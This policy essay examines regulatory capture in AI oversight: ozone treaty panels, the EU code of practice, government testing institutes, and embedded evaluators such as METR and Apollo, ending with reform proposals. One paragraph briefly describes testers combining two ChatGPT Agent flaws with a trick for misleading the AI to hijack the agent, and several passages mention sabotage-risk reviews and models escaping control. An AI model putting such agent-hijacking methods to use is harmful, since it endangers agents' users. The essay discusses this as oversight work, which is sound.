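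The ozone treaty lets governments use industry's knowledge while keeping the decisions themselves. It requires expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. One of them, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. The engineers serve as individuals and must declare their interests. Governments choose the panel's questions and decide what to ban, while the panel reports which substitutes work, what they cost and when they will be available.

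In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson credits this technical advice with much of the treaty's success. Governments tightened the treaty several times as the panels reported that substitutes were ready. It helped that competitors sat on the same committees, since an engineer who exaggerated the difficulty of a change might face a rival who had already made it. DuPont and other producers also expected to profit from substitutes.

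The arrangement worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide whose users had less to gain from giving it up. The United States obtained exemptions that let California strawberry growers keep using it for about a decade after the 2005 deadline. Expert panels can't remove a conflict of interest, but they can separate judgments about what is possible from decisions about what to require. The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on AI, but there is no equivalent of the technology panel to tell governments which AI safeguards work and what they cost.

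### How Europe wrote its code of practice

The European Union had independent chairs, mostly academics, write its code of practice for general-purpose AI with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The chairs started in September 2024 and published three drafts before the final version in July 2025. Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, while most campaigners had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access.

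The dispute over the text was about which risks companies would have to assess. Early drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of optional risks. Birhane and colleagues say the code "was diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights were optional. The final version restored some of what the third draft had removed. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide what to assess, but the only four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

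There was a legal argument for the narrower list. The AI Act ties these duties to risks from a model's most advanced abilities, while discrimination often depends on how an employer or bank uses a model. The companies had also asked for a narrower list, so either the legal argument or their influence could explain the change. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule isn't captured just because it matches what one group wanted.

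Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, which suggests looking for capture beyond the comment process.

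The study counted sources but did not measure influence, so regulators may still have given more weight to the companies' comments. But if companies contribute little evidence in public, they probably share what only they know with officials in private. The European Commission could have made the dispute over the code easier to settle by publishing a record of the developers' workshops, with the reasons for each major change.

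### Governments that run their own tests

A regulator depends less on companies' reports if it can test models itself. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The United States set up a similar body soon afterwards, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American body test new models before release.

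The institutes have found problems that the companies missed. In 2025 the American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a trick for misleading the AI and took control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Responsive regulation works best this way, when the company cooperates and no penalty is needed.

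But the company could have refused the test. An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models also has a reason not to embarrass that company. President Trump's order of June 2026 kept this weakness because it relies on developers to volunteer their models for government testing. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported that companies didn't know what they would get in return. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

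The administration soon went further than the order. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. The framework was still secret, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. If it did, Britain's institute could lose access to the American models it was created to test.

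By blocking Anthropic's models in June, the administration showed that it would use a severe penalty. Responsive regulation needs a credible top penalty, but the penalty encourages compliance only if companies know what will trigger it and what will end it. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) warned that the June order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Under such a system, a company may gain more from good relations with the White House than from a safer model. Officials can also punish a careful company for political reasons. If the rule is secret, both favoritism and political punishment are hard to prove.

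### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a finished model is too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may also cause its worst damage inside the company, months before customers see it. Apollo would benefit from this conclusion because it wants work as an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

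Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside large banks. But bank supervisors are public officials with legal powers, and even they have often been too lenient. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed denied that it was too soft. Whether embedded evaluators can do better depends largely on four details of the arrangement.

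According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says that money from a shared fund or the government would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so the two companies have other business to protect. METR is more independent because it relies on donations and can't accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does use access and computing credits that the companies provide.

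An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other auditors repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which mattered most. The risk from an AI model is also much harder to measure than smoke.

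Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but the company decides who meets that standard. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and it shares an office building with some of those employees. METR disclosed both facts. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

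METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey with poorly designed questions. A friendly evaluator can therefore still criticise a company, but METR's staff and Anthropic's managers will eventually change, and a company that disliked such criticism could hire a different evaluator next time.

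*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic, and that the company can't veto their conclusions but can remove confidential evidence from what they publish, as it did extensively in November. METR's experience was better in the spring, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

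Even with heavy redactions, the evaluators showed the public that Anthropic was less certain about how much AI was speeding up its research than its public statement suggested. In August the company had written that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could have known how much doubt it left out.

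Apollo will publish two reports under its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes a stricter rule for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives it some control over what its employees can reveal.

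Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why missing evidence is a bigger problem in AI than in accounting. Accountants check a company's books against rules that the whole profession understands, but AI evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Other researchers need to see the evaluators' evidence to improve these methods, so the science develops more slowly if evaluators publish only their conclusions.

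At present, the company decides how to respond to its evaluators' findings. Under the White House accord, evaluators report to a committee of the company's own board. METR assists the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute, but these contacts create no duty to report a danger and no power to stop it. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem can publish a warning and hope that customers, staff or legislators respond, whereas a bank supervisor can start a process that ends in a legal order.

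### Cooperating with a possible adversary

The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 wanted to close this gap. It asked for binding standards set by the government rather than AI companies, and for compulsory independent audits of both the models companies sell and those they use internally.

These demands are compatible with using the industry's knowledge. The ozone panels let companies' engineers explain what was possible while governments decided what to require. An AI regulator could ask experts from several companies whether a safeguard works and what it costs, publish their answers and then set the standard itself. Competing developers have some reason to correct one another, but they may all exaggerate the cost of a rule none of them wants. The regulator therefore needs its own testers too, with a legal right to examine models before companies use them internally.

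The government should also choose and pay the embedded evaluators. A levy of 0.3 percent on Anthropic's revenue, at the reported August rate of $65 billion a year, would raise $195 million a year. That is close to the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to spend on its partnership with Accenture, so the change would cost the company very little. It would also remove most of the company's power to reward a lenient evaluator. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit friendships with staff, though some expertise would be lost.

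A company's cooperation isn't enough evidence of its honesty. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's case for the safety of two models. METR expected verification to become more important and said its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. To guard against that, evaluators need to take records directly from the company's systems, repeat some of its tests without warning and speak to employees in private. The law would have to protect those employees from dismissal.

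Some information should stay secret, but the company shouldn't have the final say over what. A cleared official could read the full report and overrule any redaction that protected the company's reputation more than its security. A public-interest group with the same clearance could check the official's decisions, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. This is probably the hardest safeguard to introduce, because both companies and security agencies would resist it, but without it the public can't tell a cooperative regulator from a captured one.

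None of this will restrain a company determined to cheat unless the regulator has penalties it is willing to use. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the August rate. Closing the whole company would harm so many customers that few officials would dare to do it. A regulator could more credibly suspend a single model. If that model earned a fifth of the company's revenue, a 30-day suspension would cost the company about $1.1 billion in revenue, and customers could switch to older models in the meantime. The regulator should say in advance what would lead to a suspension and lift it once the company has fixed the problem. An honest company would then have little to fear from reporting its own mistakes.
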